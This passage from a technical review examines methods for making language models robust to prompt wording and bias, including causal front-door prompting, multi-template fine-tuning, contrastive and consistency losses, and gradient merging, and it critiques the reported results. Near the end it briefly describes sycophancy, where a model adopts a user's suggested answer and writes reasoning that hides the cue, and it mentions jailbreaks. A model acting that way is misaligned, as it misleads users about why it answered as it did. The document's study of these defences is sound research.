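2. A smaller model turns each chain into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into eight groups. The chain nearest the centre of a group represents it, and the group's share of the 40 chains estimates P(r | x).
3. For each representative, the program searches a training set in which every question has a wrong and a correct chain. It picks the one to three questions whose wrong chains are most similar to the representative, and puts them with both chains into a new prompt as demonstrations.
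4. The model improves the representative chain with this prompt ten times. The shares of its answers estimate P(A | do(r)).
5. The program multiplies each group's share by its answer shares, adds up the results and returns the answer with the highest total.

In one example, a merchant must choose between jewellery worth $5,000, which should gain 2.5% in a month, and gadgets worth $8,000, which should gain 1.2%. The maximum profit is $125. Self-consistency, a plain vote over the 40 chains, chose $96 by 19 votes to 18. Causal Prompting scored $125 at 0.755 and $96 at 0.173.

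The table compares self-consistency (SC) with Causal Prompting (CP). The figures are percentage accuracy, except for HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where they are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The last three rows mix ordinary test items with ones altered to mislead.

| Task | Llama 2 7B, SC | Llama 2 7B, CP | Llama 3 8B, SC | Llama 3 8B, CP | GPT-3.5, SC | GPT-3.5, CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
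| School maths (GSM8K) | 31.9 | 36.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 6.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 70.2 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 49.3 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 41.6 | 58.2 |
| Questions with three or more steps (MuSiQue) | 31.2 | 34.7 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Sentiment about one feature of a product | 53.7 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Inference between sentences | 33.6 | 50.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
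| Fact checking | 72.2 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 86.5 |

Causal Prompting did better in all 21 comparisons, so it is a useful method on these models. But the results don't show that the gains came from removing a confounder.

### Does anything hidden point into the prompt?

U can confound the prompt and the answer only if it influences the prompt, and it is hard to see how it could in an experiment. The model's weights don't change, and a person or a program sets the prompt, so nothing inside the model can alter it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same graph for social bias in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, and they acknowledge that giving a model a concrete prompt can be viewed as fixing the value of the query.

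If so, running the model on a prompt is already an intervention, and the shares of its sampled answers estimate P(A | do(x)) directly. A front-door estimate should agree with them. In the merchant question, $125 made up 45% of the sampled answers, but its front-door estimate was 75.5%. The front-door procedure is probably measuring something else, which in this case is more useful.

When a template makes a model favour "Positive" on an empty input, that bias is part of the prompt's causal effect, so even a perfect estimate of P(A | do(x)) would include it. Correcting the bias means removing the template's effect while keeping the review's. This requires deciding which part of the prompt the answer should depend on, and it involves no hidden common cause.

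The graph is best defended as a description of the training text rather than of the experiment. When someone wrote a film review that later entered a training set, their opinion influenced both the wording and the rating at the end, so opinion is a confounder in that text. A model that learned to predict such text has learned its correlations, so one could treat the model's probabilities as observational data and use the front-door formula to calculate causal effects from them. Zhang and colleagues come close to this argument when they trace U to spurious correlations in pre-training and fine-tuning data.

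But on this reading, the three conditions have to hold for the people who wrote the text. Their wording would have to affect the rating only through reasoning they wrote down, and most reviewers write down none. The inner sum would also have to run over prompts as they occur in that text, with weights that don't depend on the reasoning r. Causal Prompting instead keeps the test question fixed and changes only the demonstrations, which it picks for their similarity to r. The prompt therefore depends on r again, which the formula's weights were meant to prevent.

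Prompts can be confounded when users choose them, as in a chatbot's records. Anyone who wants to know which templates work best then needs to adjust for the confounders or run an experiment.

### Does the written reasoning carry the whole effect?

When a model produces its final answer, it can draw on the whole prompt as well as the reasoning it has just written, so the prompt's influence need not pass through the written text. Zhang and colleagues cite research arguing that models may follow some implicit reasoning, in which case the answer need not follow from the written chain. They use this to motivate the hidden variable U, but it counts at least as much against their first condition, because a chain that doesn't determine the answer can't carry the prompt's whole effect.

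One could test the condition by holding the written chain fixed, changing a spurious feature of the prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. In the merchant example, the chains mattered a great deal, since at least 80% of the new answers agreed with whichever representative chain the model received.

The graph also has no arrow from U to the reasoning, though the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such an arrow is possible but say they left it out because it would make the graph very difficult to handle. They justify this by saying that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. In the merchant question, the wrong chains compute both profits correctly and then choose the gadgets because their total value is higher. But that mistake is in the written chain, so whatever caused it had already influenced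 the reasoning.

In a plainer case, Yang and colleagues asked which of two receptionists, one Jewish and one Black, had stolen merchandise, without giving evidence against either. Some of the sampled chains blamed the Black receptionist and cited stereotypes about crime as the reason, which is the kind of influence the missing arrow would represent.

If U influences both the reasoning and the answer, the path R ← U → A is open and holding the prompt fixed doesn't block it, so the third step of the derivation fails. The weights P(r | x) are also biased. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, half of the sampled chains contained the argument that a high-school student must be a greater risk-taker than a retiree, so the formula gives that argument half the weight. Only the improvement step, which shows the model stereotyped reasoning next to a corrected version, can reduce the argument's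 influence.

### Where the gains come from

Causal Prompting uses 40 chains and 80 further answers, while self-consistency uses 40 votes, so extra sampling might explain Causal Prompting's lead. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the number of votes as high as 100. With equal compute, Causal Prompting still did better and kept improving while self-consistency levelled off, so extra samples alone don't explain its lead.

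The demonstrations are a better candidate, since the second round gives the model corrected mistakes, which the voting method doesn't use. But when the researchers picked these demonstrations at random, Llama 3 still beat the plain vote on three of four datasets. On the fourth, MATH, its score fell from 62.8% to 53.0%, below the vote's 56.6%.

The weights mattered more. When all 80 answers counted equally, regardless of group size, Llama 3 did no better than the plain vote on three of the four datasets and fell to 45.1% on MATH. The weights record how often the model produced each kind of reasoning, which is roughly the information a vote uses. A vote followed by guided revision therefore seems to account for most of the gain. A fair control would give self-consistency the same pairs of wrong and correct chains and the same second round.

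The merchant example points to another source. None of the eight representative chains changed its usual answer in the second round. The six that gave $125 represented 33 of the 40 chains, although only 18 chains had originally given that answer. The clustering program must have grouped chains with different answers together, and the chain at the centre happened to be right.

The main results also benefit from tuning. The method revises an answer only when the most popular answer's share of the votes is below a threshold, and the reported scores use the best threshold for each model and dataset. The paper lists only training and test sets, so this choice may have relied on the test questions. On the three tasks with fixed labels, revising every answer made Llama 3 considerably worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the wrong and correct chains in the demonstrations usually have opposite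 labels, which introduces a new prompt bias by encouraging the model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

The altered test items provide better evidence that the method weakens shortcuts. In sentiment analysis, some of these items add praise or criticism of other features, which a model should ignore. Llama 2's accuracy on the altered items rose from 42.6% with self-consistency to 64.7% with the method, while its accuracy on ordinary items fell from 75.2% to 73.0%. This pattern would be expected if the model had stopped relying on a cue that usually works. Across the three models and three tasks, the gain was larger on the altered items than on the ordinary ones in seven of nine cases.

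Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found smaller improvements in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, where they ran Causal Prompting on four question-answering datasets as a baseline for their own method. On average, it beat self-consistency by 0.7 points on Llama 2, 1.6 on Llama 3 and 1.1 on GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, the lead was 0.1 points, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 16.6. The two groups' set-ups differed, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but the size of the gain clearly depends on the details of the set-up.

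### Later front-door methods

Zhao and colleagues object that reasoning is not a valid front door when the prompt includes documents, because the documents influence both the query and the reasoning. They use a conditional version that also averages over the documents e:

$$P(A \mid do(q)) = \sum_{r,\,e} P(r \mid q, e)\, P(A \mid r, q, e)\, P(e)$$

The full formula has another sum, over alternative queries. They drop it because the query stays fixed while the model reasons, so they treat it as a constant. But the sum over other queries was the part that dealt with the hidden confounder. Without it, and with the documents fixed too, the formula reduces to

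$$\sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(A \mid r, q) = P(A \mid q)$$

This formula only splits a probability into cases, so it holds for any causal graph. The right-hand side is the model's ordinary answer distribution, which self-consistency already estimates. When the documents vary, the formula averages that distribution over them, which does not adjust for U.

Their method replaces people and places in the documents with invented alternatives and has the model reason again. It then uses the share of cases in which the changed documents lead to a changed answer as P(A | r, q, e). This is a sensible way to favour answers that come from the documents over answers from memory, but it isn't the probability in the formula. With Llama 3, the method matched the reference answer on 40.6% of questions on average, against 36.3% for self-consistency.

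Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, acknowledge that the front-door conditions may not hold for every task. Their system, ACPS, uses a small classifier to choose between the ordinary and the conditional front-door formula, and replaces long chains of thought with short sketches. The classifier sorts questions by type, such as arithmetic or questions that draw on several texts, so it can't determine whether the conditions hold. ACPS also treats the query as a constant and keeps the documents fixed.

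The reported gains of ACPS are hard to trust. Its self-consistency baseline scored 30.8% on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Zhang and colleagues got 82.4% from a plain vote with the slightly older Llama 3 8B. ACPS itself scored 79.7%, which is lower than their plain vote. On MuSiQue with GPT-3.5, ACPS has 77.0% exact matches but an average F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, of only 67.2. If both figures come from the same questions, they can't both be right, because every exact match has an F1 of 100 and the average would therefore be at least 77.0.

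Yang and colleagues' method closely follows Causal Prompting and sharply reduced social bias in several tests. On the BBQ benchmark's age questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 50.5% with self-consistency and 99.0% with their method. Many BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is "can't answer". Their method makes this clear by showing the model similar questions with correct reasoning, while their description of the self-consistency baseline mentions no demonstrations. Most of the gain may therefore come from the solved examples.

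### Biased selection in place of a hidden cause

*Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues, without assuming a hidden common cause, that gender and occupation correlate in training text because of how the text was selected. For comparison, two diseases may be unrelated in the population, but if a hospital admits only people with symptoms of at least one, a patient who lacks the first disease is likely to have the second. The diseases correlate among patients because both influence admission. Similarly, stereotypes make some combinations of gender and job more likely to appear in a corpus.

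In this account, a prompt adds a further selection, which changes the patterns the model relies on. It doesn't intervene on the model's internal variables, because nobody can set those by typing. This avoids the awkward arrow from the model's biases into the prompt. Li, Tang and colleagues derive three kinds of instruction from this account. A prompt can supply a relevant fact that doesn't mention gender, ask the model to assume that men and women are equally common in each job, or tell it not to use gender.

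They prove that if the prompts make gender independent of each of the model's relevant internal representations, its decision will also be independent of gender. The proof assumes a well-trained model that always takes the prompt properly into account, and it can't show that any particular wording achieves the independence. It also has a gap, because a decision may draw on two representations that are each independent of gender but together reveal it, just as two fair coin flips are each independent of whether they match but together determine it.

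Like Sivakumar and colleagues, they tested pronouns that could refer to either of two occupations, as when a driver gives a teacher a lift "but she had an accident". The first step of the combined method is to ask the model whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have the accident. The second is to place the model's reply before the original question, along with a statement that both jobs are equally likely for men and women.

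On sentences that require knowledge of the world, GPT-4 was 15.5 points more accurate when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, and the method cut this gap to 2.2 points. Claude 2's gap shrank from 24.6 points to 1.1, but mostly because its accuracy on the stereotypical sentences fell from 92.1% to 75.2%. Its accuracy on the other sentences rose only from 67.6% to 74.1%, so its overall accuracy fell.

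An ablation on GPT-4 tested the two ingredients separately. The researchers counted the sentences against stereotype that the model got wrong even though it had correctly answered the same question without a pronoun. These made up 26.9% with the plain question, 25.8% with only the statement about equal numbers, and 5.3% with only the model's own gender-free answer. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having the model answer a version of the question without the gender cue. The statement did almost nothing, much as instructions to avoid bias barely changed the stereotypes that Sivakumar and colleagues measured.

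## Training on many wordings of the same task

Training on many wordings of a task changes the model's weights, in the hope that the model will treat the input "Amazing." the same way under any template. Most of the work happens once, before anyone uses the model. Calibration, voting and the causal methods leave the weights unchanged, so their work must be repeated for each new prompt or question.

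### The aim and the simplest loss

Suppose t and t′ are two templates for the same task. Ideally, for every input x and answer y,

$$p(y \mid t(x)) = p(y \mid t'(x))$$

A model that answers "Positive" to everything meets this condition perfectly, so the training also has to reward right answers.

Training on many wordings of the same task is more ambitious than calibration. Calibration applies the same correction to every question, so it can't fix a template that fails only on some of them, but changing the model's weights might.

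Ordinary instruction tuning often uses one template per dataset. If every training review ends with "Sentiment:", the loss is just as low for a model that can classify reviews only after that word. Multi-template tuning puts each example in k templates and averages the loss over them:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid t_j(x_i))$$

Here y_i is the right answer to example x_i, and t_j is the j-th template. If the model relies on one template's wording, its loss under the others now rises.

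In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for reasoning and reading tests, and kept 400 for training and 50 for testing. Their program picks a training prompt at random, uses it for K training steps and then picks another. LLaMA3-8B fine-tuned this way with K = 4 had an average accuracy of 87.5% on the test prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points between prompts. Fine-tuning on one human-written prompt gave an average of 81.9% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Values of K from 1 to 8 changed the average by less than a point, and ten training prompts were usually enough for most of the gain.

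The test prompts were new, but they came from the same ten models and covered the same tasks as the training prompts. The new model also took about a quarter as long as the other fine-tuned models to finish the tests, which Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer briefly in the expected form, whatever the prompt.

### Arranging templates into batches

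A training program processes examples in batches. It averages the gradients of a batch and then changes the weights once. With eight reviews and four templates there are 32 prompts, and someone has to decide which of them share a batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared three arrangements:

- "All shuffled" mixes the 32 prompts at random.
- "All in one batch" keeps the four versions of a review together, so a batch of eight prompts covers only two reviews.
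- "One at a time" uses a single template for a whole batch, and then puts the same eight reviews in the next template. This is close to Wei and colleagues' schedule.

All three minimise the same loss on the same prompts. They differ only in which gradients the program averages before each step.

### Penalising different answers

Consistency training adds a penalty for answering equivalent prompts differently. In Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, the method is called PPCL, and its loss has three parts:

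$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{changed}} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{clean}}, p_{\text{changed}})$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the original prompt and on an altered version with the same correct answer. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for the two prompts. The weights λ set the balance among the terms.

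Qiang and colleagues altered users' requests to a voice assistant rather than the prompt template. The assistant had to identify what the user wanted (the intent) and details such as times and names (the slots). After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B classified "give me more lite" as a request for brighter lights. When two words were replaced with others that sound alike, to imitate a speech recognition error, the model classified "give mi moore lite" as a query about a contact called "mi moore". PPCL restored the right answer.

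They measured how much of the lost performance each kind of training recovered. The table averages their results over three kinds of change: words that sound alike, synonyms and paraphrases.

| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Extra examples per kind of change | Intent loss recovered | Slot loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence penalty only | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 15% |
| Altered prompts with right answers | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 49% |
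| Altered prompts with right answers | about 50,000 | 58% | 59% |
| Both (PPCL) | 3,000–6,000 | 59% | 69% |

The penalty did little by itself. Most of the recovery came from training on altered prompts with correct answers, which is multi-template training. Adding the penalty to this training worked about as well as using ten times as many altered prompts, though Qiang and colleagues tuned the three weights separately for each dataset.

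The penalty also depends on the two prompts being equivalent. One paraphrase changed "create an alarm for today at ten am" to "set a reminder for today at ten am". The fine-tuned model treated the second as a calendar request, and PPCL trained it to set an alarm instead. A reminder arguably belongs in the calendar, so the training may have removed a distinction that the user intended.

Some versions of this training work on unlabelled text. Sadrieh describes methods, including *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), that use the model's predictions under some wordings as labels for others. However, the model could learn to give the same wrong answer across wordings.

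### Pulling the model's vectors together

Contrastive Instruction Tuning, or CoIN, works on the vectors inside the model. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, start from an example with its instruction and answer, and take the vector h at the last token. The same example with a paraphrased instruction gives a second vector, h⁺, which should be close to h. Other examples with the same instruction but different answers give vectors h⁻, which should be far away. The added loss is

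$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and τ is a constant that Yan and colleagues set to 0.05. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and a single other example has 0.8, the exponents are 18 and 16, and the loss is 0.13. If both had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.69. The model can therefore lower the loss by making the paraphrase's vector more similar to the original's than the other example's is. Yan and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary one, scaled so that it doesn't dominate.

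Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, on 25 datasets and tested it on ten tasks with instructions it had not seen. They chose tasks that had appeared in training to isolate the effect of the instructions. Some of the test instructions had typos, swapped words or a random string of ten characters at the end. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than after ordinary training on the same data.

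### A comparison on unseen tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik tested all these methods under the same conditions. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from types of task absent from training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had several human-written templates. Since PPCL had no original prompt to compare the others with, they averaged the divergence over all pairs of templates.

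Their main score, Rouge-L, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer in the right order. The table gives the score with the worst template for each test dataset, averaged over datasets.

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
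| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

On the smallest Llama, using one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363 and the average from 0.479 to 0.534, while the best-template score hardly changed. Training on many templates takes more steps, but five passes over the single-template data raised the worst-template score only to 0.242, so the extra steps don't explain the gain. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest Llama, most multi-template methods lowered the worst-template score.

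PPCL and CoIN gave no reliable benefit over the plain schedules. CoIN had the highest average score among the trained versions of Qwen3 8B and the best worst-template score on Llama 3.1 8B, but on the two small models it did worse than using one template at a time. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned PPCL's penalty weight on only the two small models and took CoIN's settings from the original paper, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

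Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the gap between the best and worst templates, averaged over four models, ranged from 40% to 57% of the average score across methods. Training on a single template left the largest gap. By the same calculation, the methods that train on many templates leave a gap of about 40% to 47%. The gap is smaller for some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose best and worst scores with CoIN were 0.720 and 0.530, a gap of 30% of the average.

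Putting solved examples (demonstrations) in the prompt came close to training only for Qwen3 8B, which averaged 0.660 with four demonstrations and no training, against 0.673 for the best training method. The smallest Llama averaged only 0.192 with demonstrations. Demonstrations also lengthen every prompt, so the more people use the model, the less compute training takes by comparison.

The size of the gain depends on how the answers are scored. When Sadrieh and Štefánik had the models rank the possible answers by probability, using one template at a time raised the smallest Llama's worst-template accuracy from 40.3% to 41.8%, a far smaller improvement than the one in Rouge-L. On Qwen3 8B, the average accuracies of all the methods were within 0.3 points of each other. Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because people use models to write answers, not to rank them. That is reasonable, but much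 of the gain in Rouge-L probably comes from the models learning to give answers in a usable form under any template. The untrained Llamas scored below 0.1 on average because they largely failed to follow the prompt's format.

In Sadrieh's master's thesis, from the same research project, shuffling gave the best average scores on three of the four models, whereas training on one template at a time did better in the joint paper. PPCL's worst-template score on the smallest Llama was 0.316 in the paper and 0.371 in the thesis, though the set-ups differed slightly, for instance in the templates used for training. Differences of a few hundredths between schedules are therefore weak evidence. In both studies, training on many templates usually worked better than training on one.

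Using many templates seems to matter more than finding the best one. Sadrieh trained the two small models on the single template that had done best for each dataset in an earlier run, and neither matched the model trained on all templates. The two models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

### Why the added objectives did not carry over

An added loss can fail because training doesn't produce the change the loss is meant to produce, or because that change doesn't help. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked the first possibility by measuring the quantities that CoIN and PPCL are designed to change.

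For CoIN, they compared how similar an example's vectors were across templates with how similar the vectors of different examples were. At the last token of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, the first similarity exceeded the second by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for every other method. But the model has to choose its answer at the last token of the prompt. There, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and some of the plain schedules had a larger gap than CoIN on the Llama models.

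The design of the loss is a likely reason. The paraphrase always has the same answer as the original, and the contrasting example always has a different one. Because the answer is already in the text during training, a model can use it to tell the two apart and learn little about the instructions.

Sadrieh tried to fix this by applying the loss at the last token of the prompt. This raised the difference there from 0.21 to 0.61 on the smallest Llama and from 0.08 to 0.61 on the smallest Qwen. However, the average Rouge-L score fell by 0.4 points on the Llama and 4.4 on the Qwen, and the answers became no more consistent. Across the other training methods, a larger difference at the end of the prompt was associated with better scores, but raising it deliberately did not improve them.

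PPCL reduced the divergence between templates on familiar tasks but not on new ones. On new questions from the training datasets, the smallest Llama's average divergence was 0.024 after PPCL and 0.109 after single-template training. The plain multi-template schedules alone brought it down to between 0.026 and 0.033, so the penalty reduced it only slightly further. On the unseen tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence of all the methods, at 0.088, and single-template training had the lowest, at 0.070.

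This also helps reconcile the comparison with the original results, since Qiang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both tested on tasks the model had trained on. PPCL may still help someone fine-tuning a model for one known task, but there is less reason to expect it to help someone who wants a general model that is unaffected by wording.

### When templates call for opposite changes

Sadrieh and Štefánik explain the weakness of putting all templates in one batch by looking at the gradients. Consider a model with only two weights and a review in two templates. To lower the loss under template A, training would change the weights by +3 and +4. Under template B, it would change them by −1 and +3. A normal batch averages the two:

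$$\frac{(3,\,4) + (-1,\,3)}{2} = (1,\; 3.5)$$

The two templates change the second weight in the same direction but the first weight in opposite directions. Averaging the changes moves the first weight by only 1, which is less than A's change and in the opposite direction to B's. The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.57, so they point roughly the same way. Their average length is 4.08 and the averaged step has length 3.64, so about 11% of the length cancels.

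In the two Llama models, the similarity was about 0.54 and 18% to 20% of the length cancelled. At least two templates produced changes of opposite sign in 57% of the weights in the small model and 64% of the trained weights in the large one. Opposite signs were most common in the early layers. In the large model, the share of weights affected fell from about 80% in the first layer to below 60% in the last, which fits the idea that early layers deal more with surface wording.

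The 57% and 64% figures make the conflict between templates look worse than it is. A weight counts as contested if even one template's gradient has the opposite sign from the rest, however small that gradient, so the share grows with the number of templates. If the signs were random, the gradients from five templates would conflict on 94% of the weights. Gradients from different reviews in a single template would also conflict on some weights, and ordinary training works despite this.

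The effect on scores is mixed too. In the joint paper, putting all templates in one batch gave the highest worst-template scores on both small models. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that it narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates mainly by lowering the best template's score. Using one template at a time doesn't remove the disagreement either, because the first weight would move up in one step and down in a later one.

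### Merging the gradients

Sadrieh's thesis proposes a different way to combine the gradients, borrowed from methods for merging separately trained models. Prompt-TIES replaces the plain average with these steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each template on the same examples.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining entries across templates. The sign of the total decides the direction of the change.
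4. Average only the entries that have this sign.

In the two-weight example, without step 2, the total for the first weight is 3 − 1 = 2. Because the total is positive, only template A's entry of 3 counts. The second weight gets the average of 4 and 3, so the result is (3, 3.5) instead of (1, 3.5). Prompt-DARE differs only in step 2, where it drops a random 20% of the entries and divides the rest by 0.8 to keep their expected value the same.

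Sadrieh trained with both methods and measured how much the score for a question varied across templates, counting only questions that the model answered acceptably under at least one template. The table gives this variance, along with the average and worst-template scores, for the two small models.

| Training | Llama 3.2 1B, average | Worst | Variance | Qwen3 0.6B, average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
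| All shuffled | 0.522 | 0.309 | 0.114 | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.124 |
| One at a time | 0.540 | 0.369 | 0.115 | 0.539 | 0.416 | 0.124 |
| All in one batch | 0.504 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.111 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.067 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.056 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.481 | 0.331 | 0.063 | 0.540 | 0.441 | 0.056 |

The variance roughly halved, while the average score barely fell on the Qwen and fell more on the Llama. The score on the worst template didn't reliably improve. The merged models answered individual questions more consistently, but templates that were bad for a whole dataset stayed bad. Merging gave the lowest variance on every dataset except HellaSwag, where a few templates fail on nearly every question.

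A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the shuffled model's answers had varied most. The Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but on one of those four the answer was always wrong. The measured variance can also fall because a model got worse. If it used to get a question right under one template and now gets it wrong under all of them, the question drops out of the calculation. The Qwen model's average barely changed, which suggests that this is not the main effect there, but it may matter more for the Llama model.

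Merging gave no clear advantage on the two larger models. To save computation, Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPCL had the lowest variance, and on Qwen3 8B the merged models were about average. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA's added weights don't line up between templates, so merging them one by one makes little sense. Only the small models had all their weights trained, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. Merging also requires storing one gradient per template, which would take a lot of memory for a large model.

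### The same question in four formats

Templates usually keep the kind of answer the same. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, changed that as well. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had language models rewrite each one as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Each format had three paraphrases, and a model "solved" a format if it got at least two of them right. Their robustness score is

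$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{share of questions solved in all four formats}}{\text{share of questions solved in at least one}}$$

They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on different versions of the training questions. The table gives all results in per cent.

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
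| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 90.4 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 30% in all formats, chosen for inconsistency | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| All questions in all formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 |

The multiple-choice control had as many training examples as the two 30% versions but did not improve consistency, which shows that variety mattered and not just the amount of training. Rewriting 30% of the questions gave most of the benefit. Choosing the questions on which the untrained model was least consistent helped slightly on GLM4-9B, but not reliably on Llama 3.1 8B.

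Guessing can inflate the share of questions solved in at least one format. A model that guessed independently on the true-or-false and four-option questions, and failed the rest, would solve about 58% of questions in at least one format. Many questions in the robustness score's denominator are therefore probably lucky guesses, which makes the score lower than it should be. The share solved in all four formats is harder to reach by luck, and it was only about one in five after full training. Some failures may come from the rewriting, since human annotators judged that the rewritten questions kept the original answer in 91.7% of cases.

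An open question is harder than one that lists the options, because the options give information about the answer. A model that fails the open version may not know the answer well enough to produce it, so a change of format is not a purely spurious feature. Model size improved robustness more than the training did. GLM4-32B's robustness was 28.9% without this training and 33.3% after training on all formats.

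The gains were small on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems. Training on all formats raised GLM4-9B's accuracy on open questions from 23.4% to 24.6% and on multiple-choice questions from 54.3% to 55.2%. Training only on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice accuracy further, to 56.0%, but lowered accuracy on open questions to 22.3%.

### Ignoring a suggested answer

Some prompts contain a cue that points towards a particular answer. If a user adds "I think the answer is B", a model may choose B and then write an explanation that never mentions the suggestion. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained against such cues without any correct answers. The method takes the model's own reasoning r on the plain question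 x and trains the model to produce it when the cue is present:

$$L = -\log p(r \mid x \text{ with the cue}), \qquad r \text{ drawn from the original model's answers to } x$$

Like PPCL, it trains the model to answer two prompts the same way, but it only moves the answer to the prompt with the cue toward the answer to the plain prompt. This assumes that the answer without the cue is better. If the model answers the plain prompt wrongly, it learns to be wrong with the cue as well.

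Chua and colleagues built tests for nine kinds of bias on seven question-answering tasks, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on only one kind. Biased reasoning of that kind fell by 86% on tasks outside the training set, and biased reasoning of the other kinds fell by 37% on average. The smaller reduction matters more in practice because developers can't list every misleading cue in advance.

This transfer looks better than PPCL's in Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, though the two studies measured different things. A suggested answer tends to push the model towards one particular option, so learning to ignore such hints could help on many tasks. Paraphrased templates have no shared effect of this kind for a model to unlearn.

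*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the same idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a forbidden request in misleading text to get a model to comply. It compared training on outputs, as Chua and colleagues did, with training the model's internal activations to match those for the plain prompt. Training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, while training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods generate their targets from the model itself, so developers don't need to write new example responses whenever the model changes.

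A model should ignore some cues but not others. A colon after "Sentiment" is never evidence about a review, but a user's opinion sometimes is. A doctor who suggests a diagnosis usually has reasons, and a model that always answered as if the doctor had said nothing would throw that evidence away. Consistency training treats well-founded and baseless suggestions alike, because its target is always the answer the model gave without the suggestion.

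## Training on counterfactual and rebalanced examples

Some methods check whether cues in the prompt go with particular answers, then change the data or the weight of each example until those cues no longer predict the label. Training on many wordings varies the prompt without this check.

### Breaking a correlation in the counts

Suppose a company trains a sentiment model on 100 reviews from each of two websites. The prompt template ends with "Verdict:" for reviews from the first site and "Sentiment:" for reviews from the second. If 90 of the first site's reviews are positive and 90 of the second's are negative, a model could label 90% of the training examples correctly using only the template.

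Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each review in the other template, with the same label. Inverse propensity weighting keeps the original 200 items but multiplies the loss on each one by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{K \; p(\text{cue} \mid \text{label})}$$

K is the number of values the cue can take, here two. The propensity p is the share of items with a given label that have a given cue value. Positive reviews with "Verdict" have a propensity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.56, while those with "Sentiment" have a propensity of 0.1 and a weight of 5. The last row of the table is the sum of these weights.

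| | "Verdict", Positive | "Verdict", Negative | "Sentiment", Positive | "Sentiment", Negative |
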